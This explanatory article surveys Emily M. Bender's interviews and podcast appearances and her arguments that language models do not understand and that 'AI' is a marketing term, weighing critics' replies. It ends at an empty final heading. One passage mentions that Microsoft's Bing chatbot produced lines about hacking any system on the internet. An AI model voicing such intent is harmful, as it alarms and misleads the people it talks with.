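# Emily M. Bender's interviews and podcast appearances on AI hype

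## Who Emily Bender is and where she has spoken since 2021

Emily M. Bender is a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington and one of the best-known critics of the artificial intelligence industry. Since 2021 she has argued in podcasts, broadcasts and newspapers that chatbots such as ChatGPT do not understand the text they produce, and that the companies selling them overstate what the chatbots can do. She often appears with Alex Hanna, a sociologist and director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). The two wrote the 2025 book *The AI Con* and host a podcast together.

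A large language model (LLM), the core of a chatbot, is a system trained on very large text collections to predict which pieces of words are likely to come next. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical system able to do most or all intellectual tasks as well as people, though definitions differ. Existential risk, in this debate, is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent catastrophe of similar size. AI hype means claims that overstate what systems sold as AI do or will do, and Bender includes claims that the systems are dangerously powerful.

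Bender came to the subject of AI hype from research on grammar. One strand of her research, she told Hendrix (2023) in *Your Guides Through the Hellscape of AI Hype*, is multilingual grammar engineering, which means writing the grammars of different languages as explicit rules that a computer can use to work out a sentence's structure. (In the transcript of a 2024 Carnegie Council podcast, *Linguistics, Automated Systems, & the Power of AI, with Emily M. Bender*, the host credits her with experience in "multilingual prompt engineering", which is a different field.) She grants that grammar engineering is far removed from the public debate over AI, but says it informs her view of what understanding a language involves. Around the end of 2016, she also began working on the effects of language technology on society.

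TIME put Bender on its 2023 list of leading people in AI and noted that she does not consider herself an AI researcher. By then the field had a norm named after her, the "Bender rule", under which researchers should at least say which languages their models work on. She thought too many researchers tested a system on English and wrote as if the result held for all languages.

Outside linguistics, Bender is best known for two papers. She wrote the first, in 2020, with the computational linguist Alexander Koller. It is known as the octopus paper, after its thought experiment about an octopus that learns to imitate conversation without understanding it. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which she wrote with Timnit Gebru and colleagues in 2021, asked whether language models could be too big and gave the field a widely quoted metaphor. In its abstract, she and her co-authors recommend weighing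 environmental and financial costs first, documenting training data carefully, and looking for research directions other than ever larger models. Gebru and another co-author, Margaret Mitchell, who signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", both lost their jobs at Google, Gebru in December 2020 during a dispute over the paper and Mitchell about two months later. As a result, reporters were writing about the paper months before its presentation at a conference in March 2021.

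### From technical podcasts to the evening news

Bender lists her appearances by type and date on *Media*, a page on her university website. She calls the list a selection, complete only up to November 2020, so the counts below are minimums. They also exclude the podcast she hosts.

| Year | Guest podcasts | Radio |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4 | 1 |
| 2022 | 2 | 4 |
| 2023 | 14 | 8 |
| 2024 | 16 | 4 |
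| 2025 | 28 | 13 |
| 2026, to 20 July | 12 | 2 |

In 2021 she spoke mostly to people who build language software or study language. In February she discussed what neural language models cannot do on Rasa Chats. On 25 March, about two weeks after the conference, she and Mitchell talked about the parrots paper on the TWIML AI Podcast, a machine-learning show. She appeared on the linguistics podcast The Vocal Fries in August and on Gradient Dissent, another machine-learning show, in September.

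The 2022 row has few entries, which is a little misleading because Bender discussed that year's big story on television. On 11 June the Washington Post reported the Google engineer Blake Lemoine's claim that LaMDA, the company's conversational language model, was sentient. Over the following days Bender appeared on BBC News and Al Jazeera, and on 14 June the Guardian published her article under a headline about human-like programs that "abuse our empathy". Later that month she appeared on the comedian Adam Conover's podcast Factually! and the public radio programme Here & Now.

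Within two weeks of OpenAI releasing ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, Bender was explaining it on a Seattle public radio station. She also discussed it on the local television station KIRO 7 before the end of the year. New York Magazine profiled her in *You Are Not a Parrot* (Weil, 2023). Between late February and early April 2023, the Neue Zürcher Zeitung, El País, La Repubblica and Zeit Online each published an interview with her. That May, she was a guest on The New Republic's podcast The Politics of Everything. The other guests were a Washington Post reporter and the science fiction author Ted Chiang.

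Bender told Hendrix that the attention was "a little exhausting". She said that before ChatGPT, much of the work had been pushing back on hype inside the research community, but now she was mostly saying the same things to new audiences. She also repeated a journalist's remark that plenty of people get paid to produce AI hype and nobody gets paid to combat it.

Bender's podcast appearances stayed steady in 2024, and a good share were on shows hosted by language enthusiasts. One was Lingthusiasm's *Helping computers decode sentences*, a friendly episode about how computers process words. Her appearances peaked in May 2025, when *The AI Con* came out. Of her 28 guest podcast appearances that year, 17 were in May, and on 14 May alone she appeared on three podcasts and three radio programmes.

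Hanna joined Bender for most of the tour, and the two play different roles in a conversation. On Intelligent Machines, a technology podcast from the network TWiT, Hanna complained that technology journalism had turned into access journalism. Bender gave reporters narrower advice, telling them to be "very, very skeptical about claims of functionality", especially when a company backs them with something that looks like an academic paper.

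Bender's 2026 appearances included Robert Wright's NonZero podcast in January and a June episode of The Hot Dish on AI's promised benefits for rural America. IEEE Spectrum also interviewed her in June about the parrots paper, five years after its publication. Her latest guest podcast appears to be Rust Belt Science's *The AI Con*, an episode about language, education and what people lose to AI. The episode is undated, but its notes link to a CNN story of 18 September 2026.

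Bender was back on local television on 19 November, the day Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, made its stock-market debut. KIRO 7's *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026) reported her concern that the new money could buy influence over officials and turn regulators toward hypothetical dangers. She wanted them to look at "the real harms", listing the environment, labour, education and health care. She said the people to listen to were those with data centres in their communities and those losing work because a boss says a machine can do it.

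### Two visits to Tech Won't Save Us

Technology critic Paris Marx hosts Tech Won't Save Us, a weekly show meant to dispute how Silicon Valley describes itself. Bender has been a guest twice, two years apart.

The first episode, Tech Won't Save Us' *ChatGPT Is Not Intelligent*, came out on 13 April 2023. Two weeks earlier, she and her co-authors had published a reply to the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause in training the largest AI systems. Marx brought up that letter, and in particular why Elon Musk was backing it. The episode also covered what it means to call ChatGPT a stochastic parrot and how the industry uses language to sell its story. The reading list included material on ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s chatbot, and on companies that were firing their AI ethics teams while releasing generative AI.

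Hanna joined Bender for the second interview, on 22 May 2025, which was prompted by the book. The episode, *Generative AI is Not Inevitable*, which Marx made in partnership with The Nation, covered the harms of generative AI, how the industry keeps the public invested while its promises go unmet, and what people can do to push back. It also touched on a New York Magazine report about students' use of ChatGPT. In the two years between the interviews, the focus of Marx's programme had moved from what the technology is to how to resist the business around it. The titles of Bender's other bookings shifted similarly, from language models in 2021 to mostly describing a con by 2025.

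### Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000

Bender's own show grew out of a group chat. In 2020 she joined weekly video calls with Hanna and three other researchers, Deborah Raji, Amandalynne Paullada and Emily Denton, and the group wrote two papers on the data and tests used in machine learning. After the calls lapsed, they kept the chat, where they could, as she put it to Hendrix, "collectively and quietly roll our eyes". In the summer of 2022 she came across a long blog post by the Google executive Blaise Agüera y Arcas on whether machines can learn how to behave. She wanted to heckle it in the style of Mystery Science Theater 3000, an American television comedy in which a man and his robot companions mock bad films. Bender had never seen the programme, but Hanna had, and she volunteered.

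They began in August 2022 on Twitch, a live-streaming site, and had to find new streaming software halfway through the first episode. The one blog post took up three episodes. Bender was already criticizing hype in threads and posts, but she thought this text had so much wrong with it that a written response would be too tiring. Neither host expected the series to last, but by July 2023 they had a producer and were releasing the recordings as a podcast.

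When Bender is a guest, the interviewer picks the questions and can raise objections. On their own show, she and Hanna choose a text and go through it on air, usually without its author there to answer. They close with "Fresh AI Hell", a run of short items they want to mock. In one interview, Bender called the show "therapeutic and irreverent", and Hanna rejected the idea that they should first acknowledge how impressive the systems are, because plenty of people were already celebrating the technology. An episode is not a measured reply to the strongest case for AI, and the hosts do not present it as one.

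The targets of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 have become more prominent. *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026) took on essays about superhuman AI by Sam Altman, Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg. *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (16 November 2026) discussed leading Democrats who were courting the technology industry after elections in which, according to the hosts, voters had rejected AI boosters and data centres.

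It is hard to say how far any of this reaches its targets. Bender told Hendrix in 2023 that she got little pushback over the show and a great deal over the parrots paper. Hanna offered one counterexample. A paper reporting "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4 had cited a 1994 letter on race and IQ, and after she and Bender attacked the citation, the paper's lead author got in touch about removing it. Bender would not credit the show, because she had also been complaining about the citation on Twitter. She hoped that people with decisions to make would hear the show and conclude that a chatbot is neither a source of information nor a replacement for therapy. She also wanted more attention to managers who use the technology to weaken labour, and praised the Hollywood writers, then on strike, for raising the issue.

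### Friendly hosts and unfriendly articles

Most people who invite Bender already agree with her. The Good Robot, a feminist podcast about technology, introduced her and Hanna in 2024 as "AI ethics legends". KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine* called them "AI hype busters", and Techtonic's *Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna, authors, "The AI Con"* (2025) started from the premise that listeners need a way to push back. 404 Media's *Ridicule as Praxis (with Emily Bender and Alex Hanna)* was about why ridicule works on technology companies, and the host and guests apparently agreed that it does.

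Leo Laporte of Intelligent Machines was less accommodating and suggested to the pair that they might be fighting a losing battle. In TWiT's account, Bender answered by pointing to the car. The tyre industry had lobbied to tear up rail systems, she said, and "We took a wrong turn there," but that did not oblige anyone to take another. This is a decent answer to the charge that the technology is inevitable, but it doesn't address whether the technology works. Sympathetic hosts have little reason to press that question, so the interviews are a very good record of her views but a weaker test of them.

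Under the heading "Pieces that need contextualizing", Bender lists fourteen articles and broadcasts from 2022 to 2025 that she thinks got the story wrong, most of them with a comment or a link to her response. Some of her complaints are about accuracy. She says the BBC severely misquoted her in an August 2024 piece about AI-written recipes and corrected it about a month later, after she had asked for a correction without success and written about it in her newsletter. The Dutch weekly De Groene Amsterdammer published a long article about her without interviewing her and, she says, misrepresented her views in many places.

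Other complaints are about framing. The Atlantic quoted her correctly as calling a new OpenAI model a "magic trick", but she thought the context made it sound like praise. MIT Technology Review did something similar with "everything machine", her critical term for a product pitched as able to do any task. In other entries, she objects to the journalist's premise, as when she faults one article for treating chatbot output as a potentially valuable source of information. An editor could fairly call that a disagreement rather than an error like the one in the BBC case.

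Her sharpest entry is about "Good Robot", a series that Vox ran in March 2025 on its podcast Unexplainable. The series is unrelated to the podcast that called her a legend. She regrets giving the interview. She writes that the host talks over her and presents the octopus thought experiment as a story about "an AI", like the paperclip maximizer, a parable about a machine that destroys the world in pursuit of a trivial goal. She also calls the series "steeped in TESCREALism". The word comes from an acronym that Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined for a group of futurist movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism.

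The same page includes criticism of her book, with a link to a New Scientist review whose headline calls *The AI Con* "one-sided". Her film section has two entries for 2026, *Ghost in the Machine*, which premiered at Sundance in January, and *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*. Under the second, she wrote "This film is terrible" and linked to her own review.

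## Why she says language models do not understand

Bender argues that language models do not understand text because nothing in their training connects words with what people mean by them. She was making this claim well before ChatGPT, and her case against AI hype rests on it. She often begins her explanation with an older use of the same technology that she likes.

### Ranking one string above another

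In the Carnegie Council interview, Bender uses automatic transcription as an example. Someone says that it is difficult to recognize speech. The part of the program that handles sound produces two candidates, because "recognize" sounds a lot like "wreck a nice". The language model then selects the one that looks more like its training text.

In the textbook version of the method, the program picks the words that make this product largest:

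P(sound | words) × P(words)

P(sound | words) is the chance that those words would produce that sound. P(words), which the language model estimates, is the chance of those words occurring at all. Suppose the sound fits both candidates equally well, but "recognize speech" is a thousand times more likely as a string of words. The program then correctly chooses "recognize speech" without any information about what speech is.

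A language model estimates the probability of a string of text by multiplying the probability of the first piece by the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. The same model can also generate text. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every piece that might come next, and the program picks one, adds it to the string and repeats. Bender traces the idea to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s and counts spellcheckers, machine translation and the T9 keypad on old mobile phones among its uses.

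### Form, meaning and an octopus

Form is the spelling or sound of words, and meaning is what people use them to convey. The two are hard to tell apart in a language you know well because you take in both at once. Bender suggests imagining a page in a language and script you don't know. You can tell that it is language and that it means something, but you can see only the shapes.

The argument that she and Koller made in the octopus paper, and that she has repeated in interviews since, runs as follows:

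1. A language pairs forms with meanings.
2. Understanding an utterance means getting from its form to something outside the language, starting with what the speaker is trying to communicate.
3. A model trained only on text gets form and nothing else.
4. Such a model therefore cannot learn how forms and meanings pair up, however much text it gets.

The argument applies to models trained only on text. Bender and Koller accepted in 2020 that a model might learn some meaning from additional data that connects words to the world, to the extent that the data captured what speakers intended.

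On the neuroscience podcast Brain Inspired in 2022, Bender illustrated how much listeners add to the words they hear. A reasonable grammar of English gives 32 different analyses of the sentence "Have that report on my desk by Friday." The report could be about the desk, for instance, and "by Friday" could name its author. People don't notice these other readings because they use what they know about offices, deadlines and the person speaking. In her view, words are clues to what a speaker intends, and listeners work out much of the meaning themselves.

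Weil retells the story of the octopus in her profile. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is good at statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. It then starts answering in B's place without A noticing. One day A is attacked by a bear and asks how to fight it off with some sticks. The octopus has no idea what bears or sticks are, so it cannot give useful advice.

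In the paper, A also sends instructions for building a coconut catapult. The octopus can get away with a stock compliment in reply, because A will read meaning into it. The bear is harder for the octopus because A needs an answer that works.

The story resembles John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows a program for answering Chinese messages and fools the people outside. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle concludes that running a program could never produce real understanding. Bender and Koller draw a narrower conclusion, about what a system can learn from form. Their octopus also gets caught, unlike Searle's man, who keeps passing the test.

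That ending is no longer a good guide to what chatbots can do. Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the bear question and printed its useless answers in an appendix. Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears. They are reworking advice from people who knew what a bear was, while the octopus had only heard two islanders chatting. But this difference suggests that the octopus failed at least partly because it had heard so little. If so, the bear example can't show that form alone is never enough.

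### The mind behind the text

Bender attributes chatbots' apparent understanding to the way people read. To interpret a sentence, she told the Carnegie Council, readers consider what they know about the writer and what the writer probably thinks they have in common. They then work out what the writer could have been trying to say with those words, which means imagining a mind behind the text. Readers do the same with text from ChatGPT and must then remember that there is no mind there, a step she called "difficult."

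She applied this to the New York Times reporter Kevin Roose's conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which produced lines about hacking any system on the internet. She told Weil that one response is to treat the chatbot as an agent with ill will. The other, which she clearly prefers, is to notice that the technology encourages people to read an agent into it.

Evelina Fedorenko, an MIT cognitive scientist who studies language in the brain, agreed with much of this when she appeared with Bender on Brain Inspired. She said that in ordinary life, things that produce coherent language have thoughts, so inferring thought from language isn't crazy, but it is a fallacy. Bender added that although language is one of the main ways people learn about each other's inner lives, producing it is not the same as having an inner life.

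If Bender is right that readers imagine a mind behind the text they read, then testimony from people who sensed a mind in a chatbot, such as Blake Lemoine's about LaMDA, is weak evidence of one. But readers also imagine minds behind human writing, and they are right to. Because this habit would lead people to see understanding in a chatbot whether or not it had any, the case that chatbots don't understand still depends on her argument that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning.

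### Whether words can get meaning from other words

Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford, rejects the idea that meaning requires a reference to something outside language. He told Weil that this was a standard but narrow position in twentieth-century philosophy of language. He prefers distributional semantics, which treats a word's meaning as a description of the contexts in which the word appears. On that view, a model that has processed billions of words would have a good deal of meaning. But when Weil asked him to define meaning, he said, "Honestly, I think that's difficult."

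Manning and Bender had argued about this on a conference panel in July 2022. Manning compared children's language learning to the way a model trains itself on raw text. Bender said that children learn through relationships with the people who care for them, and that communication needs at least two people working together to agree on what one of them meant.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill gave a more developed version of the opposing view in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They start from conceptual role theory, which holds that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. To understand "checkmate", for example, you need to know how it relates to kings, attacks and legal moves, and pointing at a chessboard won't help much without that knowledge. Piantadosi and Hill argue that language models probably capture important parts of meaning in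 this sense. They also argue that nobody can settle the question from a model's training data or design, because the answer depends on how the model's internal states relate to one another. If they are right, Bender would have to examine those internal states before concluding that a model trained only on text has no meaning.

On Brain Inspired, Fedorenko offered evidence that text carries a lot of information about the world. She said that people blind from birth have much the same knowledge as sighted people of how colours relate, and the same grasp of the difference between a glance and a glare. She concluded that language repeats much of what people learn by seeing.

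Bender first objected that it is dehumanizing to compare language models to deafblind people, as others do when they cite such cases. That may be a good reason to avoid the comparison, but it doesn't rebut Fedorenko's evidence. Her better reply was that no particular sense is necessary, because people experience the world in many overlapping ways and share those experiences with others. This gives them a "toe hold" in language, and from then on they can learn a great deal through language alone. She answers people who quote Wittgenstein's idea that meaning is use by saying that "use isn't just distribution". Use happens between people in a particular situation, and a record of which words appear together leaves most of that out.

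This is a substantial concession, because if a blind person can learn about colour mostly from what others say, then words can teach things the learner has never perceived, provided the learner has something to start from. How much the learner needs to start from is an empirical question, and Bender allowed that building artificial models might help answer it.

The education writer Stephen Downes objected more bluntly, in response to Weil's profile, that the octopus and parrot analogies beg the question. He has a point, because if meaning is defined as a link to something outside language, a model with access only to language lacks it by definition. Bender's definition isn't arbitrary, since it accounts for how listeners choose among 32 readings without noticing. Still, Manning isn't making a beginner's mistake by using a different definition.

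Bender and Fedorenko also disagreed about what the models had achieved. Fedorenko's group had predicted activity in the brain's language areas from the internal states of language models, and she thought the models made a decent language component for a larger system. Bender accepted the brain research but said the models captured too little of language for that role. She said that predicting the next word may be part of what people do, but that this doesn't mean a system trained to do it captures what is central to language.

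### Systems that get more than text

The premise that a model is trained only on form described the models of 2020 well, but it fits current products less well. Developers now train many models on images paired with text, and they use human ratings to steer the answers. They also give models rewards for answers that a program can check, such as a correct solution to a maths problem or code that passes its tests.

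Bender brought up the human ratings in the Carnegie Council interview because of the poorly paid workers in Kenya who had to look at awful material. Eryk Salvaggio (2026), a writer and artist sympathetic to her, asked how the ratings affect her argument. In a line-by-line reading of the parrot passage, he began with the claim by Bender and colleagues that generated text is not grounded in communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind. He had the most trouble with the part about the reader, because an industry now adjusts these systems to suit an imagined reader.

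Salvaggio also questioned the paper's statement that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, because much of the internet consists of people doing that. He defends the statement by arguing that the data preserves the surface of their writing but loses the intent behind it. He illustrates this by saying that a dog can go to church but cannot be Catholic.

Bender is less convincing about chatbots that look things up. Such a chatbot can check whether a train has left, but she thinks this changes little about meaning because the answer arrives as more text. However, a live timetable is updated when the train leaves, which gives it a weak connection to the world that a fixed collection of old text doesn't have.

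In a line she often repeats, Bender told students at Harvey Mudd College in November 2024 that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 Ball, according to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*. She has a point about a model trained only to continue text, since that training doesn't reward truth as such. But she is wrong about a model whose training rewards correct answers, and a system that reliably solves hard problems isn't doing so by luck in any ordinary sense. Her main argument, that language models do not understand, doesn't depend on this claim, because a system can be reliable without understanding, as a pocket calculator is with arithmetic.

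Research on how these models work internally bears more directly on the word "parrot". Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at particular answers. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated a representation of Texas and then used it to reach Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas representation with one for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. In another test, the model activated candidate rhymes before it began writing a line of verse. When the researchers suppressed one of them, "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

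The swaps show that these representations affect the output. A model that gets to Austin by way of Texas is doing more than repeating a familiar sequence of words. The researchers cautioned that their method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also did not show that "Texas" in the model refers to the actual place. Piantadosi and Hill would look for meaning in this kind of internal structure, while Bender can answer that the model learned it from form.

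### Bubeck and Wright

Bender publicly defended her position on 25 March 2025 against Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, lead author on the "sparks" paper about GPT-4. According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), she called the claim that language models understand extraordinary, and said the data needed to check it must not be hidden. In her view, giving a system text and getting text back only tests how closely it models its training data, even if the exchange may look like reasoning.

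Bubeck said that benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, measure progress but cannot show understanding. People have to judge that by probing a system themselves, he said. He said understanding is "in the eye of the beholder" and suggested that people ask whether a chatbot has helped them understand more. By the end, he described understanding as a continuum and the models as part parrot and part spark.

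Bubeck's suggestion doesn't address whether models understand, since a good textbook also helps people understand things without understanding anything itself. Bender's request for open data was reasonable, because nobody can tell a new answer from a remembered one without knowing what a model was trained on. But if every good answer only shows how well a system models its training data, no answer could count as evidence against her view. Bubeck also said that mathematical breakthroughs might come, and in 2026 they did, which makes it hard to explain the models' best work as copying.

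Robert Wright, a journalist who writes about evolution and religion, interviewed Bender and Hanna on 20 January 2026. Lawfare's podcast introduced him as someone who believes that today's models genuinely understand. In *The Case Against AI* (Wright, 2026), they discussed stochastic parrots, Chinese rooms, semantics and whether language models are really black boxes. They spent a little over three minutes on whether AIs "understand" things.

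### What the parrot is for

Bender coined the term "stochastic parrot." "Stochastic" means governed by probability, and the definition Weil quotes describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without any reference to meaning. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u" on 4 December 2022, four days after the company released ChatGPT.

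Bender did not find the joke funny. She told Weil that people make this move "ridiculously frequently", and that they want so badly to believe the models are intelligent that they lower their estimate of themselves to match. This fairly explains what is unpleasant about the joke. Her answer to Fedorenko is more useful on the serious idea behind it, that human speech may also depend heavily on prediction. She can accept that people predict words and deny that this is all they do.

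*Unsafe AI for Education* (2025) interviewed her about how the phrase "stochastic parrots" has influenced the way people talk about AI and teaching. She has also used other names for language models, which are less charming but harder to turn into a joke about people. In 2022 she was calling them "text synthesizing machines", and later "synthetic text extruding machines".

In 2026 she tried to clarify what "stochastic parrot" had meant, in a May essay called *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions* and in her June interview with IEEE Spectrum. She says the phrase describes large language models and is neither an insult nor an empirical hypothesis. AInauten's *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on “Stochastic Parrots”*, a short summary of the interview, adds that she meant it only as a label for language models that generate synthetic text, never for all AI.

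The reply counters a common kind of rebuttal. If the phrase isn't a prediction about what models will fail to do, then a high exam score or a new proof doesn't refute it. Neither does a success by another kind of system, such as one that predicts protein shapes.

If impressive answers can't weaken the claim that language models do not understand, then invented references and silly mistakes can't support it. The octopus story is also hard to reconcile with such a claim, because it includes a prediction that a system with only form will be exposed when somebody needs real help. The description of the models can still be inaccurate, since "haphazardly" is a claim about how they work, and the Anthropic experiments are evidence against it.

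She also accepted in 2026 that models trained on images together with text may have "understanding" in an extremely thin sense. This is consistent with what she and Koller wrote in 2020, but it makes her usual flat "no" harder to apply to chatbots that take pictures as well as words. For those chatbots, her disagreement with Bubeck is partly about degree, since linking the word "bear" to photographs of bears is a start, though far from knowing why someone with a few sticks is shouting about a bear.

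## Why she calls "AI" a marketing term and rejects talk of AGI

Bender objects to the term "artificial intelligence" because it lumps unrelated things together and people mostly use it to sell those things. She could still make this objection if a chatbot understood every word it produced, so it doesn't depend on her argument about form and meaning.

### A name for a grant proposal

Bender told KQED in October 2025 that "artificial intelligence" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies. Since John McCarthy coined the term in 1955, she said, people have used it to sell "some magic do-everything technology" and raise money, first from research funders, then from the US defence department and now from venture capitalists. Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) quotes her as saying that when companies say AI, they mean "venture capitalists, please give us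 money".

In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) recounts how McCarthy used the phrase in a proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth College in 1956. One of his three co-authors was Claude Shannon, whose earlier work led to language models. The four wanted to study programming languages, neural networks, machines that improve themselves and several other topics. In her account, they needed a label for all of this that would appeal to a funder and set them apart from Norbert Wiener, who was doing related work under the name cybernetics. They also conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Calling this a conjecture, she points out, spared them from supporting it or defining its terms.

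The United States and Britain later cut AI funding after official reports, in 1966 and 1973 respectively, noted great enthusiasm and poor results. During these "AI winters", researchers went on working on speech, images and other specific problems, often without using the term "AI". This is better evidence for Bender than the grant proposal is, because work that continues when its label goes out of fashion can't have depended much on the label. The proposal is weaker evidence because plenty of research fields got their names from people looking for money, and those names can still come to mean something.

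### Proteins, faces, speech and chat

Bender separates technologies by what they do. One program calculates the likely shape of a protein from its amino acid sequence. Another compares photographs to find those of the same person. Transcription software turns recorded speech into text, and a chatbot produces text in response to text. Success at one of these tasks is little evidence of ability at the others.

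She thinks grouping different technologies under the name "AI" is partly a way to sell them. Chatbots are persuasive because people imagine a mind behind the text, and a company selling another kind of software can benefit from that impression by calling its product AI too. The label even covers programs that supposedly detect criminals from photographs of their faces. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, quotes her proposal to replace "AI" with "mathy maths" or SALAMI, short for Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences. She intends questions like "Does the SALAMI understand?" to sound ridiculous. The substitution is a good way to notice what the word "intelligence" adds to a sentence, though a silly name would make any question sound ridiculous.

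When KQED's host mentioned using an "AI transcription tool", Bender said she would call it automatic transcription. She thinks using it can be acceptable because the staff have the recording, can correct the text and can switch products if one keeps getting non-Anglo names wrong. She thinks they should still ask about privacy and the people whose labour went into the tool.

Bender sees no reasonable uses for chatbots like ChatGPT. Her example is a medical question typed into an old-fashioned search engine, which might return links to the Mayo Clinic, a regional university hospital, the television doctor Dr. Oz and a patients' forum. A reader can weigh each source and perhaps meet other patients on the forum. A chatbot mixes the sources into one answer, and she thinks the reader loses the chance to learn which ones to trust. That loss is serious for medical questions, but it matters much less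 to someone who wants a chatbot to shorten an email they wrote themselves and can check the result, as KQED's staff check a transcript.

People can still give "AI" a working definition, and Bender says that discussions without one risk incoherence. Her article quotes criteria that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out in 2024. The criteria are whether a person would need creative effort or training to do the task, whether the system's behaviour came from examples or a search rather than directly from a programmer's code, and whether the system acts with some autonomy and flexibility. She also cites Ali Alkhatib, who objects that such definitions miss the point because AI is an ideological project to centralize power. Alkhatib's version may explain why an institution buys a system, but it wouldn't help a regulator decide which software a rule covers.

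Bender has since offered something close to a working definition herself. *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026) recommends "probabilistic automation" as a general term for many, though not all, of the things sold as AI. Protein prediction, face matching, transcription and chatbots all fit it reasonably well, so they do have something in common. Her article also describes the systems under the label as separate and purpose-built, which is less true of current chatbots, since a single model can translate, write code and describe a photograph. Her argument still supports a weaker claim, useful to buyers, that knowing a product is "AI" reveals almost nothing about whether it works.

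The argument also creates a problem for critics, because it implies that "AI doesn't work" is as vague as "AI works". In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue that because the term doesn't refer to one coherent thing, protesting against AI as if it did reinforces the industry's hype.

### AGI and the everything machine

In slides for a medical audience, Bender described text-generating systems as "Not 'AI', and definitely not 'AGI'". Her objections to the term "AI" also apply to "artificial general intelligence", and she questions the word "general" as well. She asks whether a system qualifies by doing something that only people could do before, or must do anything people can do, and what counts as something people can do. Many definitions rely on human intelligence, a concept she also considers ill-defined and traces to race science and the belief that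 a single number can measure a person's mind.

Bender thinks researchers switch between several meanings of "general". A spam filter generalizes if it works on emails that its developers didn't use to build it. A training method is general if developers can apply it to emails or to X-rays, even though each resulting system does only one job. AGI is much more ambitious, because it requires a system that learns as flexibly as people do. Bender says researchers have treated very large image collections and sets of language tests as stand-ins for that kind of generality, and made unsupported claims about "understanding". She also sees a social harm in trying to make machines learn everything from data, because somebody has to turn all of human experience into data.

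Bender's practical objection is to what she calls everything machines, a term she credits to Timnit Gebru. She told the Carnegie Council that large language models as people now use them "are not for anything", so nobody can test how good they are at everything. On her media page, she says everything machines are not effective or appropriate technology because they are "effectively impossible to evaluate".

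She is right that no set of tests covers every possible task, but a system can still be shown to work for a particular one. A hospital can test a chatbot on discharge letters without testing it on other tasks, and if the letters are accurate, the chatbot is effective for letters. The hospital can't treat a high score on a law exam as evidence about the letters. Her argument works against marketing a system as generally capable, but much less well against using it for a task on which somebody has tested it.

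The same goes for the definition of AGI. Anyone who predicts its arrival can supply a list of tasks and a pass mark. People will dispute the list, but they can check a system against it.

### Questions for a clinic

Bender told the Carnegie Council that people should ask of any automation what task it takes over and why that task, what its inputs and outputs are, what data its developers trained it on, and how they evaluated it. People should also ask who benefits, how the system fails, and whom it harms when it works and when it fails. She thinks some systems would never get started if people always asked these questions.

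She had a chance to ask these questions at her physical therapist's office, which was trying out a note-taking system for two weeks. The therapist, who knew something about her research, asked for permission to record the appointment, and she declined. *Why you should refuse to let your doctor record you* (Bender and Muldowney, 2026) gives nine reasons for refusing, which supply most of the answers below.

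| Question | The clinic's recording and note-taking tool |
|---|---|
| What does it automate, and why? | Drafting the note for a patient's chart, to cut paperwork that clinicians often do unpaid at home |
| Input | A recording of the appointment, which goes to an outside company |
| Output | A draft note for the clinician to correct |
| Training data | The clinic has to ask the seller; the tool is less accurate for speech unlike the data |
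| Evaluation | Count errors and omissions in notes written with and without a draft |
| Who benefits? | Clinicians, if they keep the time saved; employers, if they fill it with more patients |
| Who suffers harm when it works? | Patients who speak less openly on a recording; clinicians who lose time to reflect on a case |
| How does it fail, and who suffers? | It records something wrong or leaves it out; patients get worse care, and clinicians whose speech it handles badly have more to correct |

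The tool does one job, so a clinic can evaluate it, and Bender and Muldowney want studies of how much misinformation charts contain with and without automatic drafts. They expect clinicians to catch wrong statements more easily than missing ones, because it is hard to notice what a tidy draft leaves out. They also report a side effect that an accuracy test wouldn't detect. Doctors used to these tools sometimes switch to technical language in front of the patient to get the right terms into the note, which leaves medical interpreters unsure whether to translate.

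One clinician told the health magazine POZ that the software took care of "tedious work" and let him get home to his family earlier. According to the magazine, nearly a third of physician practices use such software.

Bender and Muldowney reply that in an underfunded health system, the time saved will go to seeing more patients rather than spending longer with each one. This is a prediction about employers, and it assumes that the software saves time. Seeing more patients also isn't obviously bad for the people on the waiting list. The pair's privacy objection is stronger because it holds however well the software performs. In a September thread, Bender (2026) also objected that the promise of AI freeing up time for important things devalues the tasks people hand over. In a clinic, a therapist may notice an inconsistency while writing the note.

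### Selling the future

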